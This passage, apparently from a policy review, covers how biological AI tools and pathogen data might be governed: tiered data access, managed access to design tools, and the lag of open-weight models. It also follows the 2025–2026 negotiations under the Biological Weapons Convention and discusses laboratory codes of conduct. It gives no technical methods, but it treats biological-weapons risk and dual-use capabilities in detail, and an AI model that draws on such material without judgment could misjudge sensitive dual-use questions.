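| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with a record of use |
| BDL-2 | Traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Accredited users only |
| BDL-3 | Traits of viruses likely to infect people, such as how easily they spread | Approval of each use |
| BDL-4 | Changes that make potentially pandemic viruses more dangerous than known natural strains | Screening in advance |

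At the top two levels, scientists would work in a "trusted research environment". They would send their code to a secure computer that holds the data, and only results that had passed a check could leave. Researchers in England already study health records this way through OpenSAFELY. Scientists could also train AI models there, but could not take away the weights of a model trained on the most hazardous material.

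The plan covers only newly created data. An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules, which would apply to private companies as well as government-funded scientists. Bloomfield and colleagues want clear definitions, guaranteed deadlines and a right of appeal, because American committees that control access to human genetic data can take months and sometimes make decisions that look arbitrary. The plan would also lift restrictions on data about a pathogen that is causing a serious outbreak.

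They argue that data controls could make open models safer to publish, because restoring a missing ability would be harder without the relevant data. Maiwald and colleagues provide some evidence for this. Their models learned about a family of viruses mainly from data on that family, not from data on other families. (The two teams share members, including Maiwald.) But most of the data that matters for current protein models is already public, so the value of a rule for new data depends on how much future models will need measurements that nobody has made yet.

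Bloomfield and colleagues expect measurements of how a virus behaves to be especially important, because its behavior is hard to predict from its genetic sequence alone. They concede that several models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone. If larger models can learn the rest of a virus's behavior from sequences, the levels would need revising.

### Managed access to design tools

Few developers currently restrict their biological tools. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* examined 1,196 models, nearly all released since September 2024, and found documented safeguards in 3.2%. The survey found them in 95% of the leading language models but only 1.4% of the other models. Only 2.5% of the models had a documented risk assessment.

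About 23% of the models had open weights, but developers had published the code needed to run 58% of all the models and the training data for 46%. Someone with a small model's code and training data may be able to reproduce its weights. Developers have also adapted a few base models many times. Of the 253 models adapted from an existing one, 58 came from the ESM-2 family, the design that Maiwald and colleagues used in their experiments. Restricting a future base model could therefore affect many later tools, but ESM-2 itself is already public.

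Most of these tools are not especially dangerous, so a sensible policy has to identify the ones that are. RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, made a Global Risk Index to do this. They identified 1,107 tools from 76 countries and assessed 57 of the most advanced in detail. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* lists 13 of the 57 as "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 as "Amber", meaning that they deserved a closer look. Chan and colleagues report that 61.5% of the tools the index classed as potentially dangerous were fully open source. The index showed no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how easily people could obtain it, so developers were not holding back the riskier tools.

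The index is a snapshot of a fast-changing field, and RAND is now building an observatory to assess new tools as they appear. It will provide summaries for the public, fuller assessments for trusted governments, and a calculator that developers can use to estimate the risk of their own tools. The work has also reached the treaty community. UNIDIR's *How can the Biological Weapons Convention address the dual-use challenges* (2025) describes a briefing at which specialists from RAND Europe and CLTR discussed such tools with an official from the BWC's support unit.

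NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) recommends limiting access to the riskier tools to users verified as legitimate, with stricter controls for tools that pose more risk. This would also give developers a basis for overseeing what approved users do. Feldman, Feldman and Anton's *Know Your Scientist* (2026) proposes a three-tier version modelled on the identity checks that banks use against money laundering. The paper favours checking people over checking outputs because nobody can yet reliably predict what a new biological sequence will do, so a filter may miss a novel threat.

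Managed access requires the developer to withhold the model's weights. A growing number of companies already offer biological design through a website or programming interface, which lets users run the models without seeing the weights or training data. NTI's spring scan describes this as a middle course between open and closed. It is easier for a company than for a university group, which may have no staff to vet applicants or maintain a service for years. Universities produce most of the publicly documented models, so managed access would probably need public funding to work.

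### A lead of a few months

Restricting one company's weights does little if someone else soon publishes an equally capable model. *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* reports an Epoch AI estimate that the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, trail the leading models by about four months. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues estimated six to twelve months, though the two figures may not measure the same thing. On either estimate, open models have by now caught up with Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic put under stricter protections in May 2025. These estimates concern general ability, and a model could lag further in biology if its developer had filtered the training data. Still, whatever help Opus 4 could give a novice is probably now available without a company's safeguards.

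The value of a delay of several months depends largely on whether governments and suppliers use it, for example to improve the screening of DNA orders. How much harm an open release adds is unclear. Chan and colleagues treat as an open question whether such a model gives an attacker more than published research and search tools already do. The answer may well change from one generation of models to the next.

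Design tools are even easier to reproduce. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023) warned that rules written for chatbots might not suit these tools, because they need less computing power and their developers often publish them. The warning has held up well. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025 2026* gives the example of AlphaFold 3, which predicts the shapes of proteins and how they fit together with other molecules. Six months after it appeared, other developers released Boltz-1, an open competitor of comparable ability that took a quarter of the computing power to train.

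Governments can't rely on computing power to decide which biological tools to regulate. Some have considered or adopted reporting rules for models trained with very large amounts of it, but GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* points out that such rules may miss dangerous design tools. According to Epoch AI, even the largest training runs for specialised biological models use about a hundredth of the computing power used to train a leading chatbot. Epoch AI thinks good data is scarcer. That favours Bloomfield and colleagues' approach, at least for future tools, because new biological measurements require laboratories and expertise that a programmer can't easily replace.

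### The burden on science and on poorer countries

Restrictions would affect useful research. RAND published nine proposed measures against AI-enabled biological attacks in August 2026, and Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) observes that the measures would protect tools and datasets that are also contributing to current medical advances. NTI has also warned against unduly constraining the scientific benefits. The usual reply is to keep the restrictions narrow. Bloomfield and colleagues would leave the vast majority of biological data unrestricted, and the index's results suggest that managed access could focus on a minority of tools.

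Even narrow rules could be unfair to scientists in poorer countries. The United States and China produce most biological AI models, and most other countries produce only a handful, so these scientists depend largely on tools and data from abroad. A small laboratory in a country with little biosafety regulation may also struggle to prove that it is legitimate, which a well-known university can do easily. The BWC promises its members peaceful exchange in biology, which gives their governments a reason to object to such rules. Bloomfield and colleagues ask Congress to fund a secure platform so that small laboratories can comply, and they say that every country with significant biological research must eventually adopt similar rules. They don't explain who would pay for laboratories in countries that can't afford their own platform, which is a serious gap because the plan depends on international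 agreement.

### The United States, China and open models

Neither the United States nor China can control open models alone, because a model published in one country is available in the other within minutes. Goldsmith argues in *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks* that this gives them a shared interest, since a terrorist could use an open model against either. He recommends that the United States build up its intelligence on biological threats, watch online forums for dangerous work with open models, and remain willing to exchange information with China. He also wants common standards for detecting when commercial and research laboratories develop harmful agents, and would invite China to take part.

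Both ideas seem reasonable, but neither would limit what developers publish. The first would help officials notice misuse of a model that is already public, and the second is a control on laboratories. An agreement on the models themselves would have to settle which abilities are too dangerous to release and who tests for them. Each government would also have to believe that the other was enforcing the agreement on companies that compete with its own.

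On 16 October 2026, China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that preventing misuse was one of its aims. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

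The draft is a general control on AI exports, not a biosecurity measure, and competition with the United States is clearly one reason for it. It would not affect Chinese models that people have already downloaded. But it could let Chinese officials examine some new models before their developers publish the weights, after which no one can withhold them. It will depend on the final rules, and on how officials apply them, whether they would look for biological risks and refuse a licence to a successful Chinese company if they found any.

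## The Biological Weapons Convention: compliance, verification and science review

China's draft export rules would apply to companies in China, and Anthropic's filters cover only Anthropic's models. The BWC binds governments, and nearly all have joined. The Washington Times (2025) reported 189 member states in September 2025. Scholars who want to rely more on the treaty have to show that stronger compliance procedures would hinder people making weapons. They also have to show that the members could agree on such procedures, which has proved at least as hard.

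### The treaty's working parts

The ban in Article I depends on purpose, so it already covers a weapon that someone designs with AI. Article III forbids members to help anyone else acquire biological weapons. Article IV requires each member to prohibit and prevent the same activities on its own territory. Terrorists and lone attackers can't join the treaty, so it reaches them through national law, and its effect on them depends on what laws each country passes and how well it enforces them.

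Under Article V, members agree to consult one another about any problem and can ask for clarification. Under Article VI, a member that suspects another of a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, which may investigate. But any of the Council's five permanent members can veto an investigation, including one into its own conduct.

Russia used both procedures in 2022, when it accused the United States and Ukraine of military biological work in Ukrainian laboratories. Only China voted with Russia for an investigation. *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) describes years of Russian disinformation about these laboratories. Russia was able to publicise its accusation through the procedures, but neither led to an independent investigation.

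Article X, the part of the treaty that matters most to many poorer members, commits all members to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes. Shearer, Vahey and colleagues, at Johns Hopkins, point out that the treaty has no protocol or institution to define this duty, so each member interprets it for itself. The same vagueness would affect a dispute over AI. For example, Anthropic at first let only some US organisations into its programme for vetted life scientists. Another government could call this a restriction on peaceful exchange, and the United States could answer that a company may choose its customers, but nobody under the treaty has the authority to decide between them.

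Members also exchange confidence-building measures, which are yearly reports on matters such as high-security laboratories, vaccine plants and unusual outbreaks. The reports are voluntary in practice, and nobody checks them. Some governments struggle to fill in the forms. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group*, circulated by the group's chair in October 2025, would encourage those governments to send partial reports for now.

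The treaty's only permanent staff work in the Implementation Support Unit in Geneva, which has four posts, one of them temporary. The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, has its own organisation with inspectors.

### Soviet cheating and the talks that failed

The Soviet Union helped to negotiate the BWC, joined it, and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, which included an anthrax plant at Stepnogorsk. After the 1979 anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk, the United States asked for an explanation, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States had no way under the treaty to send anyone to check. In 1992 Russian president Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the programme had continued in breach of the treaty.

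The members decided in 1994 to negotiate a legally binding protocol. A body called the Ad Hoc Group spent years on a draft that combined declarations, visits to facilities and investigations of suspected cheating. The United States rejected the protocol in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of companies and biodefence laboratories.

The rejection ended the talks because the group could act only by consensus. Richard Guthrie, who has reported on BWC meetings for two decades, points out in CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) that had the group not needed consensus, the other members could have carried on without the United States, as several delegates wanted. A protocol that left out the country with the largest biotechnology industry would have been much weaker, but it would have given the world some experience of biological inspections,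 which is still very limited. Verification returned to the agenda only in 2022, when the members set up the present Working Group.

### How inspections might hinder a programme

Many specialists doubt that inspectors could verify compliance. The equipment and processes that make a medicine can also make a weapon, so an inspector can't immediately tell which is being made. Fluegel reports that some BWC experts increasingly think true verification may be impossible for this reason.

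This objection largely does not apply to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's case for inspections, which does not depend on inspectors finding a weapon. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, she cites Iraq, the Soviet Union and Aum Shinrikyo as evidence that the threat alone of an inspection or a police visit can disrupt a programme. The people running it may pause work, move equipment, and perhaps destroy documents and some of their biological material.

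Moving a weapons programme, destroying its documents and material, or dispersing its staff to hide it from inspectors would raise the barriers to a weapon. Organisms are sensitive to changes in their surroundings, so a process that worked in one building may fail in the next, and staff have to adapt it again, which took three years at Stepnogorsk. Destroyed documents and material have to be replaced in secret, and a dispersed team loses its shared knowledge. An inspection could therefore set a programme back in tacit knowledge (3), materials (4) and joining the stages (5), even if the inspectors found nothing.

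The argument is weaker for a programme that does not need to move anything when inspectors arrive. A military project inside a respectable institute, with a plausible medical purpose and ordinary equipment, can leave everything in place. The Soviet Union hid much of its work inside a nominally civilian organisation. Inspectors could still interview staff at such an institute and ask who was paying, and a manager could not be sure what they would notice. But a good cover story reduces the panic that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument depends on.

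### What the record supports

Iraq is the best evidence for her argument, although the UN Security Council, not the BWC, sent the inspectors there after the 1991 Gulf War. They could go almost anywhere, and sanctions backed them up. Iraq still denied having made biological weapons until 1995, and admitted it only after inspectors had found purchases that civilian laboratory use could not account for. Investigators who searched the country after the 2003 invasion found no sign that it had rebuilt the programme. Intrusive inspections probably did a lot to prevent that, though sanctions also played a part. A treaty that has to satisfy every member is unlikely to give inspectors comparable powers.

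The Soviet programme thrived under a treaty without inspections, so its survival doesn't show that inspections fail. Russia, the United States and Britain agreed in 1992 to visit one another's sites, but the arrangement broke down within a few years. The US government and the Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* both assert that Russia and North Korea have offensive programmes today. Both countries belong to the BWC. If the assertion is right, membership hasn't stopped two governments that wanted biological weapons, and a few years of limited visits didn't permanently end Russia's effort.

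The Aum Shinrikyo case supports a different policy, because the cult had reason to fear the Japanese police, not an international inspectorate. Treaty inspectors would mostly visit sites that a government had declared or that another government had accused it of hiding. A small group's rented building would normally be neither. For groups like this, the relevant part of the treaty is Article IV, which calls for national laws and policing. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's phrase "inspection or police activity" covers both approaches, but a verification agreement would directly provide only inspections.

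Guthrie gives the BWC much of the credit for biological weapons spreading less widely than people had feared. This claim is hard to test. Cross and Carus attribute the limited spread to the weapons' lack of military value, and the treaty may also have helped by making armies less likely to look for a use for them. Neither explanation can be used to judge what inspections would add, since the BWC has never had any. The disruption argument seems sound for state programmes large enough to leave traces, but it rests on a few cases, and the strongest of them followed a war.

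### The American proposal of 2025

On 23 September 2025 President Trump promised the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead efforts to enforce the BWC, using "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". This surprised people in Geneva, because American governments had resisted binding verification since 2001. Responsible Statecraft reported that the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, immediately endorsed the idea as "brilliant", which was also a surprise given the war in Ukraine.

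AI has some plausible uses here. Fluegel mentions searching public information for hints of covert programmes and helping officials draft treaty documents. AI could also help governments with few staff prepare their confidence-building reports, or compare different governments' reports. *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?*, an article in a Georgetown University journal, argues that such work could strengthen trust among members, but that AI can't create a verification regime they have not agreed to. A program might flag a suspicious purchase, but somebody would still need the right to visit the buyer. Vogel's warning about relying on software to monitor the treaty applies here too.

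The United States gave few further details. In October the United States (2025) told a General Assembly committee that it would lead efforts to strengthen the treaty with "modern tools". It sent senior officials to a lunchtime event in Geneva on 15 December. The event's flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed "What exactly is AI?" among the questions for discussion.

The fullest account of that event is The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), by a blogger who has attended BWC meetings for 29 years. Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary for arms control, listed ways in which AI might help:

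- improving the confidence-building reports
- flagging worrying research
- monitoring supply chains
- detecting an attack early and tracing its source
- screening orders for synthetic DNA

Most of these would help governments carry out the treaty at home. In his last paragraph, DiNanno called for "new thinking" on verification but did not connect it with AI. The speakers avoided a question about how to establish that an AI verification system worked. The United States submitted no working paper on the proposal to that month's session.

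The Trench concludes that Trump had no concrete system in mind. Fluegel had already conceded that AI would not solve verification, but he thought BWC members were paying too much attention to the proposal's technical weakness and too little to the political opening, since a reluctant American government had publicly said it wanted the treaty enforced. He suggested offering the administration something it would like, such as a way to export American AI tools to poorer members under Article X. Such exports would help with capacity and reporting but would do little to reveal a hidden weapons programme.

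Fluegel also warned in December 2025 that the opportunity was fading for lack of follow-up, and events so far support his warning. When the Working Group met in August 2026, it began with only one working paper, from Iran, about attacks on medical facilities. American diplomats at the session questioned the words "legally binding" in the text on verification. The proposal has drawn useful attention, but it hasn't given members a system to assess. *Statement on Biological Weapons* (Lentzos, 2025) had called the renewed interest both an opportunity and a responsibility, but there is little evidence so far of anyone acting on that responsibility.

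### The proposed science and technology mechanism

The BWC has no standing body of scientists to advise its members. Review Conferences, which take place about every five years, are supposed to consider new science, but diplomats do most of the talking. Lentzos, Littlewood and their co-authors had suggested such a body as one way to assess AI, and the Working Group has been drafting a plan for one. The table shows its three parts from the October 2025 draft, with the committee size that delegates settled on in February 2026.

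| Body | Members | Meetings | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review Group | One expert from each member state that nominates one | Four days a year | A broad review of the assigned topics |
| Reporting Committee | Up to 25 experts, chosen from governments' nominees | Two meetings a year, of three days each | Findings and recommendations |
| Temporary working group | Up to 15 experts, including outsiders | As needed, for a limited time | A report on one technical question |

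A Review Conference would first choose broad themes by consensus, and AI and biology could be one of them. In the draft, the members' annual meeting could then assign narrower topics, such as the risks of biological design tools. The Review Group would discuss each topic first, so that every country could take part. It would send its review to the Reporting Committee, which would study the topic in more depth. If the committee found it lacked the expertise, it could recommend a temporary working group. In August 2026 delegates agreed that the Review Group would report to the members every year, and that each Review Conference would receive a compilation covering five years.

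The draft would let these bodies advise on AI but not make rules about it. They could tell governments which developments posed a significant risk, which ones might help to enforce the treaty, and how countries were regulating the technology. They could not make a company hand over test results or let them examine a model. This is a serious limit, since the most recent evidence on uplift comes from developers testing their own products.

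Advice could still be useful to governments, which have to choose between companies' own assessments, studies by groups the companies partly fund, and sceptics who rely mostly on history. Governments that distrust all three would take a report seriously if Chinese, American, Indian and Brazilian scientists had all signed it. The report could also settle what counts as uplift and which experiments would measure it.

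#### How fast it could work

The members can establish the mechanism only at the 2027 Review Conference, or at an earlier special conference if they call one. Under the draft timetable, the Review Group would meet within 90 days of the conference, the Reporting Committee would hold its two meetings later in the year, and the report would go to the next annual meeting. If the conference is late in 2027, the first report would probably arrive near the end of 2028.

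Anthropic released three versions of its Mythos model between June and November 2026. An annual report could not keep up with individual models and would be better suited to questions that change over years, such as whether laboratory automation is reducing the need for practised skill. A temporary working group might be quicker, but under the October 2025 draft, creating one requires enough money and a "silence procedure", in which a proposal passes unless a member objects by a deadline. One objection could therefore prevent a study of AI. Delegates disagreed about this step in February 2026, and in August they agreed on a paragraph about creating such groups for a specific time.

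Even setting up the mechanism is awkward. CBW Events' *Slow progress at the Eighth Session and some reflections on science advice* (2026) describes a plan in which the mechanism's chair would compile a list of committee members for the Review Conference to approve. But the chair would have to do this before the conference had created the mechanism, so the first members would need a special arrangement.

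The annual meeting is a bigger problem. Under the October draft, it would manage the mechanism's work, appoint its chair and receive its reports. But since 2022, Russian objections to how observers take part have kept the annual meetings from discussing anything of substance. In December 2025, the members could not agree on an agenda. If that continued, the scientists might finish their reports on time but have no functioning meeting to present them to.

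#### How independent the experts would be

Members of the mechanism would serve as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. But governments would nominate them, and the draft lists defence and military organisations among the possible sources of members. Experts would have to disclose conflicts of interest, and the chair could ask them to stay out of a particular discussion. The chair and two vice-chairs could dismiss anyone who broke the code of conduct.

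In August delegates asked what would happen if an expert did not declare a conflict of interest, and left the question open. Guthrie, who has sat on such committees, thinks experts take declarations seriously because they could lose their reputation and future funding over a false one. This is probably true of academics with public careers, but it is less reassuring about employees of a government laboratory whose superiors would prefer silence. Delegates also argued over who should replace an expert who leaves. Many opposed letting the expert's own government choose, since that would treat the expert as its representative. They settled on having the member states decide together at an informal meeting.

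The consensus rule could also weaken the reports. If every expert had to agree on every sentence, one government's nominee could remove an unwelcome finding about AI. The draft deals with this by requiring the reports to include minority views. CBW Events (2026) reported in February that even many of the delegations calling for consensus accepted this. Readers would then at least know that the experts disagreed, though a government could still cite the minority view as a reason to do nothing.

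Many of the people who know most about the leading AI models work for the companies that sell them, but the draft's list of employers for the Reporting Committee includes universities and biological companies and omits AI companies. Temporary working groups could invite specialists from industry, which seems a reasonable compromise if the groups also include people who can challenge the companies' claims.

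CBW Events (2026) reported that delegates had agreed to fund the Reporting Committee's experts from members' compulsory contributions, so a poor country could nominate someone without paying for their travel. Temporary working groups would rely partly on donations.

### The negotiations in 2026

The scientific mechanism is part of a package that also includes a similar mechanism for cooperation under Article X, changes to the confidence-building reports, and a new round of talks on verification. The Working Group can adopt its report only by consensus, and its mandate gave it 60 working days over four years.

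CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) is a day-by-day account of the session of 17 to 21 August. The chair, Ambassador Frederico Meyer of Brazil, has marked the text green where delegates have formally agreed on it and yellow where they have agreed informally. About 75% of the text was green or yellow at the end of the February session, and 93.5% was after the August session.

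The negotiations may be further from success than that figure suggests. Delegates have agreed to each green paragraph on the assumption that they will agree to the whole report, so if it fails, nobody has to stand by the green text. The yellow paragraphs, which had only informal agreement, proved weaker still. On the first morning of the August session, somebody objected to the first one Meyer tried to turn green. He adjourned early that afternoon and told delegates to go home and think about whether they wanted to be serious. The talks went better that week after he divided the hardest issues among small groups, though some delegations had only one person and could not follow them all.

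Transfer controls are among the oldest disputes. Exporting countries want to keep the right to refuse a sale that might contribute to a weapon. Some importing countries want the right to challenge refusals, and also object to economic sanctions, which negotiators call "unilateral coercive measures". In August delegates agreed on part of a paragraph about restrictions on transfers, mostly by recalling what earlier Review Conferences had said. A proposal to limit access to biological AI tools would raise the same dispute.

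On verification, CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026) reported in February that members were split over whether every measure must be legally binding or some could be voluntary. A compromise on the last day of the August session settled most of the remaining wording on what future verification talks might cover. The package offers only those talks, so inspections would still be years away even if the present negotiations succeeded completely. The October draft would create another working group, open to all members, to consider declarations, on-site visits, investigations of alleged breaches and perhaps a permanent organisation. The group would report to the Review Conference after next, due in 2032, unless members called a special conference sooner.

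The members also disagree about how much the annual meeting should be able to decide and whether the new bodies must always act by consensus. Supporters of consensus call it the basis of multilateral diplomacy. Others object that it gives each state a veto, and the history of the Ad Hoc Group supports this objection. Meyer set both questions aside in August so that other work could continue.

According to Guthrie, the vast majority of delegations support the general direction of the report, and Iran and Russia are the only two that have objected to it in recent sessions. The United States has objected on particular points. It alone opposed letting donors other than member states pay into the cooperation fund, and it held out against wording on geographical and gender balance among the scientists. Iran and the United States also both asked for more time on one proposal.

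Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 Review Conference, warned on his last working day in Geneva that without agreement in December "the whole process risks imploding". Guthrie thinks many governments would then refuse to spend another four years on similar talks. Some delegates have begun to wonder about using the 1925 Geneva Protocol instead. It bans the use of biological weapons, so scientific advice and investigations of alleged attacks could fit under it, and it has no equivalent of Article X to argue over. But it does not ban making or keeping the weapons, as the BWC does.

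The Working Group's tenth and last session opened on 7 December 2026 and was due to end on 11 December. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reports that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, addressed delegates by video message that day. He reminded them that the treaty still had no permanent scientific body, no mechanism for cooperation and no way to verify compliance, and warned that AI and biotechnology were making the means to develop these weapons easier to obtain. The annual meeting was due to follow from 14 to 16 December and set the dates of the 2027 Review Conference.

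### Whether the conditions for agreement exist

Lewis thinks an international agreement on AI and biological weapons lacks several prerequisites, including a shared view of the danger, like the one American and Soviet leaders had after the Cuban missile crisis, and agreement that it requires joint action. In his view, China and Russia are unwilling to discuss AI's risks seriously with the United States, and China seems to believe it can manage those risks without slowing down. He says China might enter talks mainly to hold back American progress, and recalls that in conventional arms talks it used to propose thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own.

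His third condition concerns who takes part. Each additional country makes agreement harder, so he considers the United Nations the wrong place to start. He also would not let company leaders negotiate as the equals of governments. The leaders of the main nuclear powers would have to support any agreement, and an agreement without China would have little value.

Some of his supporting evidence is poor. He describes biological weapons as easy to make and hard to use, although most of the state programmes on record never made an effective one. He illustrates the difficulty of remote verification with the American bombing of a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan in 1998, but the United States suspected that plant of involvement in chemical weapons, not biological ones. The example does support his general point that satellite images and a soil sample are a poor substitute for going inside a facility.

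Supporters of the BWC can answer that they are not asking for the agreement he describes. The treaty already bans AI-designed weapons, and China, Russia and the United States belong to it. Members can set up a scientific committee without sharing a theory of AI risk, and one purpose of the committee would be to help them form a common view of the danger. The August text offers some evidence for this, since delegations that agree on little else have accepted most of it.

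Lewis's doubts about verification are harder to answer. Inspections would require governments to let foreigners into their laboratories, and the members have agreed on little more than a list of verification subjects to discuss. The Working Group's experience also supports his warning about numbers, because a handful of delegations have held up a report that nearly all the others support.

Other supporters of international action would begin with fewer countries. NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit*, published on the day the two presidents met in September 2026, urged them to start addressing AI and biological weapons at once if the AI companies' reports were correct. Talks between the two countries would be close to the format Lewis expects governments to try first. They would avoid the consensus rule in Geneva and involve the countries that build most of these models. But their success would depend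 on a shared sense of danger that Lewis thinks is missing, and other BWC members would have reason to object if the two governments decided alone who may use the technology.

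## Laboratory norms, national rules and controls on supplies

Article IV of the BWC makes each government responsible for preventing biological weapons work on its own territory. Much of that job falls to people outside diplomacy, such as laboratory heads, biosafety officers, research funders, customs officials and companies that sell DNA. Most of their rules predate concerns about AI, and they apply to a dangerous project whether or not anyone used a chatbot to plan it.

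### How norms act on a scientist

Laboratory norms can influence scientists at several points. In training, students learn about the BWC and dual use, which many would not otherwise come across. A code of conduct sets out what the profession expects of its members. A committee or funder may review an experiment's risks before it starts, and colleagues may notice and report something odd once it is under way. The wider revulsion against using disease as a weapon should lead most scientists to refuse such work and the rest to hide it.

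*Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) traces this restraint to two events in early 1975. Biologists organised a meeting at Asilomar in February to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA, then a new technique, and the BWC, a treaty between governments, came into force in March.

*Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research*, an article about a Swiss initiative, compares eight codes of conduct. Many start from the principle that scientists should try to prevent harm from their work, including misuse by other people. Scientists therefore have duties, often beyond what the law requires, to assess their own projects routinely, change them to reduce risks, report and document those risks, protect sensitive material and data, and train others.

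*Responsibilities or Requirements* contrasts presenting biosecurity to scientists as part of responsible research with presenting it as a set of legal obligations. It treats the two approaches as compatible but recommends starting with responsibility. This seems sensible, because a scientist who sees security as part of good research may raise a concern that no regulation covers.

BWC members have encouraged such measures for years, though only as voluntary ones. *The vital importance of a web of prevention* lists what the treaty's Eighth Review Conference supported, including codes of conduct, a "culture of responsibility", and training for people who have access to dangerous agents or know how to modify them.

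### The Tianjin guidelines

China and Pakistan proposed a model code to BWC members in 2016. Tianjin University, Johns Hopkins University and the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies, later worked with scientists from four continents on a new version, which became the ten Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines. China formally introduced them at a BWC meeting in September 2021, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Pakistan Press BWC on New Guidelines*.

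*The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct for Scientists* (2022), a paper by China and Pakistan that Brazil co-sponsored, contains the full text of the guidelines. Under them, scientists should use biology only for peaceful purposes, know the laws that apply to them, consider security at every stage of a project, and weigh benefits against harms when they publish. They should also have regular ethics training. Institutions should set up oversight and make sure nobody uses their expertise, equipment or buildings for hostile ends. The guidelines also count people who fund, teach or manage biological research as scientists.

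None of the ten mentions AI. But they cover the misuse of biological "knowledge, tools, and technologies", so they would apply to a university group deciding whether to publish the weights of a biological design tool.

The guidelines are very general and do not specify which experiments are too dangerous, whom a worried technician should tell, or how an employer should protect someone who reports a colleague. IAP, which endorsed them, describes them as adaptable to different settings, so each institution that adopts them has to fill in these details, or little will change.

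China and Pakistan asked the 2022 Review Conference to endorse the Tianjin guidelines and encourage their voluntary use. The United States favoured endorsement at the time. CBW Events reported that by 2025 American diplomats would not accept a paragraph that endorsed the Tianjin guidelines without mentioning any others.

CBW Events describes how the dispute continued on the first day of the August 2026 session. The United States proposed deleting the sentence about the guidelines, which Russia opposed. Iran wanted the members to "take note" of the guidelines instead of "acknowledge" them. China answered that an earlier draft had used "endorse" and that China would accept nothing weaker than "acknowledge". Since the guidelines would be voluntary under any of these verbs, the argument is probably more about relations between the governments than about how scientists should behave.

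It is hard to establish whether codes and training change what scientists do. China and Pakistan's paper contains no measurements, and comparing codes can show only what their drafters want. Deliberate misuse is too rare for a trial to show whether training reduces it. Researchers could count how many risky projects scientists report or redesign after training, but more reports might mean either that scientists had become more alert or that they were doing riskier work. The best argument for training is that it costs little and that people are unlikely to report a danger they haven't learned to recognise.

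### Insiders and states that broke the norm

The norm has failed most badly when a government organised the work. Patrick and Barton (2024) cite Unit 731, the Japanese programme that tested diseases on Chinese and Korean prisoners, in *Mitigating Risks from Gene Editing and Synthetic Biology*. Doctors and scientists staffed the unit, so professional ethics evidently gave little protection once the state wanted the work done. Most Soviet weapons researchers did not know what their work was for, so they could not report it. Anyone who did know would have had to report it to the government that ran the programme.

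Laboratory norms and supply controls may not stop a lone insider. Patrick and Barton name Bruce Ivins, a US government microbiologist, as the sender of the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people and injured seventeen. The FBI came to the same conclusion, but Ivins died in 2008 before any trial. If the FBI was right, he had spent his career among people who knew the rules, and they did not stop him. Supply controls would not have helped much either, because he already had the material and the skill.

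Some groups reject the norm from the start. In *Biodefense Blind Spot*, Nabi (2026) thinks the taboo still restrains states, and that COVID-19 may have strengthened it by showing how much damage disease can do. But he argues that technical difficulty, rather than the taboo, held terrorists back, and that AI has removed much of that difficulty. His claim that the knowledge threshold has "collapsed" is stronger than the laboratory evidence supports, since novices in the Active Site trial rarely finished the central tasks even with AI. His distinction between states and terrorists is still useful, because a professional code of conduct doesn't restrain people who never wanted to join the profession.

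Nobody knows how many such people there are. Patrick and Barton quote a former US health official as saying that American intelligence had once identified 3,000 apocalyptic groups. Cross and Carus know of no such group seeking biological weapons today. Both claims can be true, because a group can expect the end of the world without planning to cause it.

### Oversight of risky research

Research funders can enforce limits that codes of conduct only recommend. In July 2026 the US government announced that it would stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function" research, certain work that gives pathogens harmful new properties. The policy also tightens control over research with partners in foreign countries of concern. Agencies were due to implement it in mid-November, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

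Earlier American rules mostly required extra review of risky work. The new policy bans funding for seven categories of such work, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese article on the reaction among scientists. The categories include work that could help a pathogen spread or evade the immune system, the revival of extinct pathogens, and research on "mirror life", hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of life's normal molecules. An independent government board, rather than the agency that wants to fund them, will assess proposals that might fall under the ban. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

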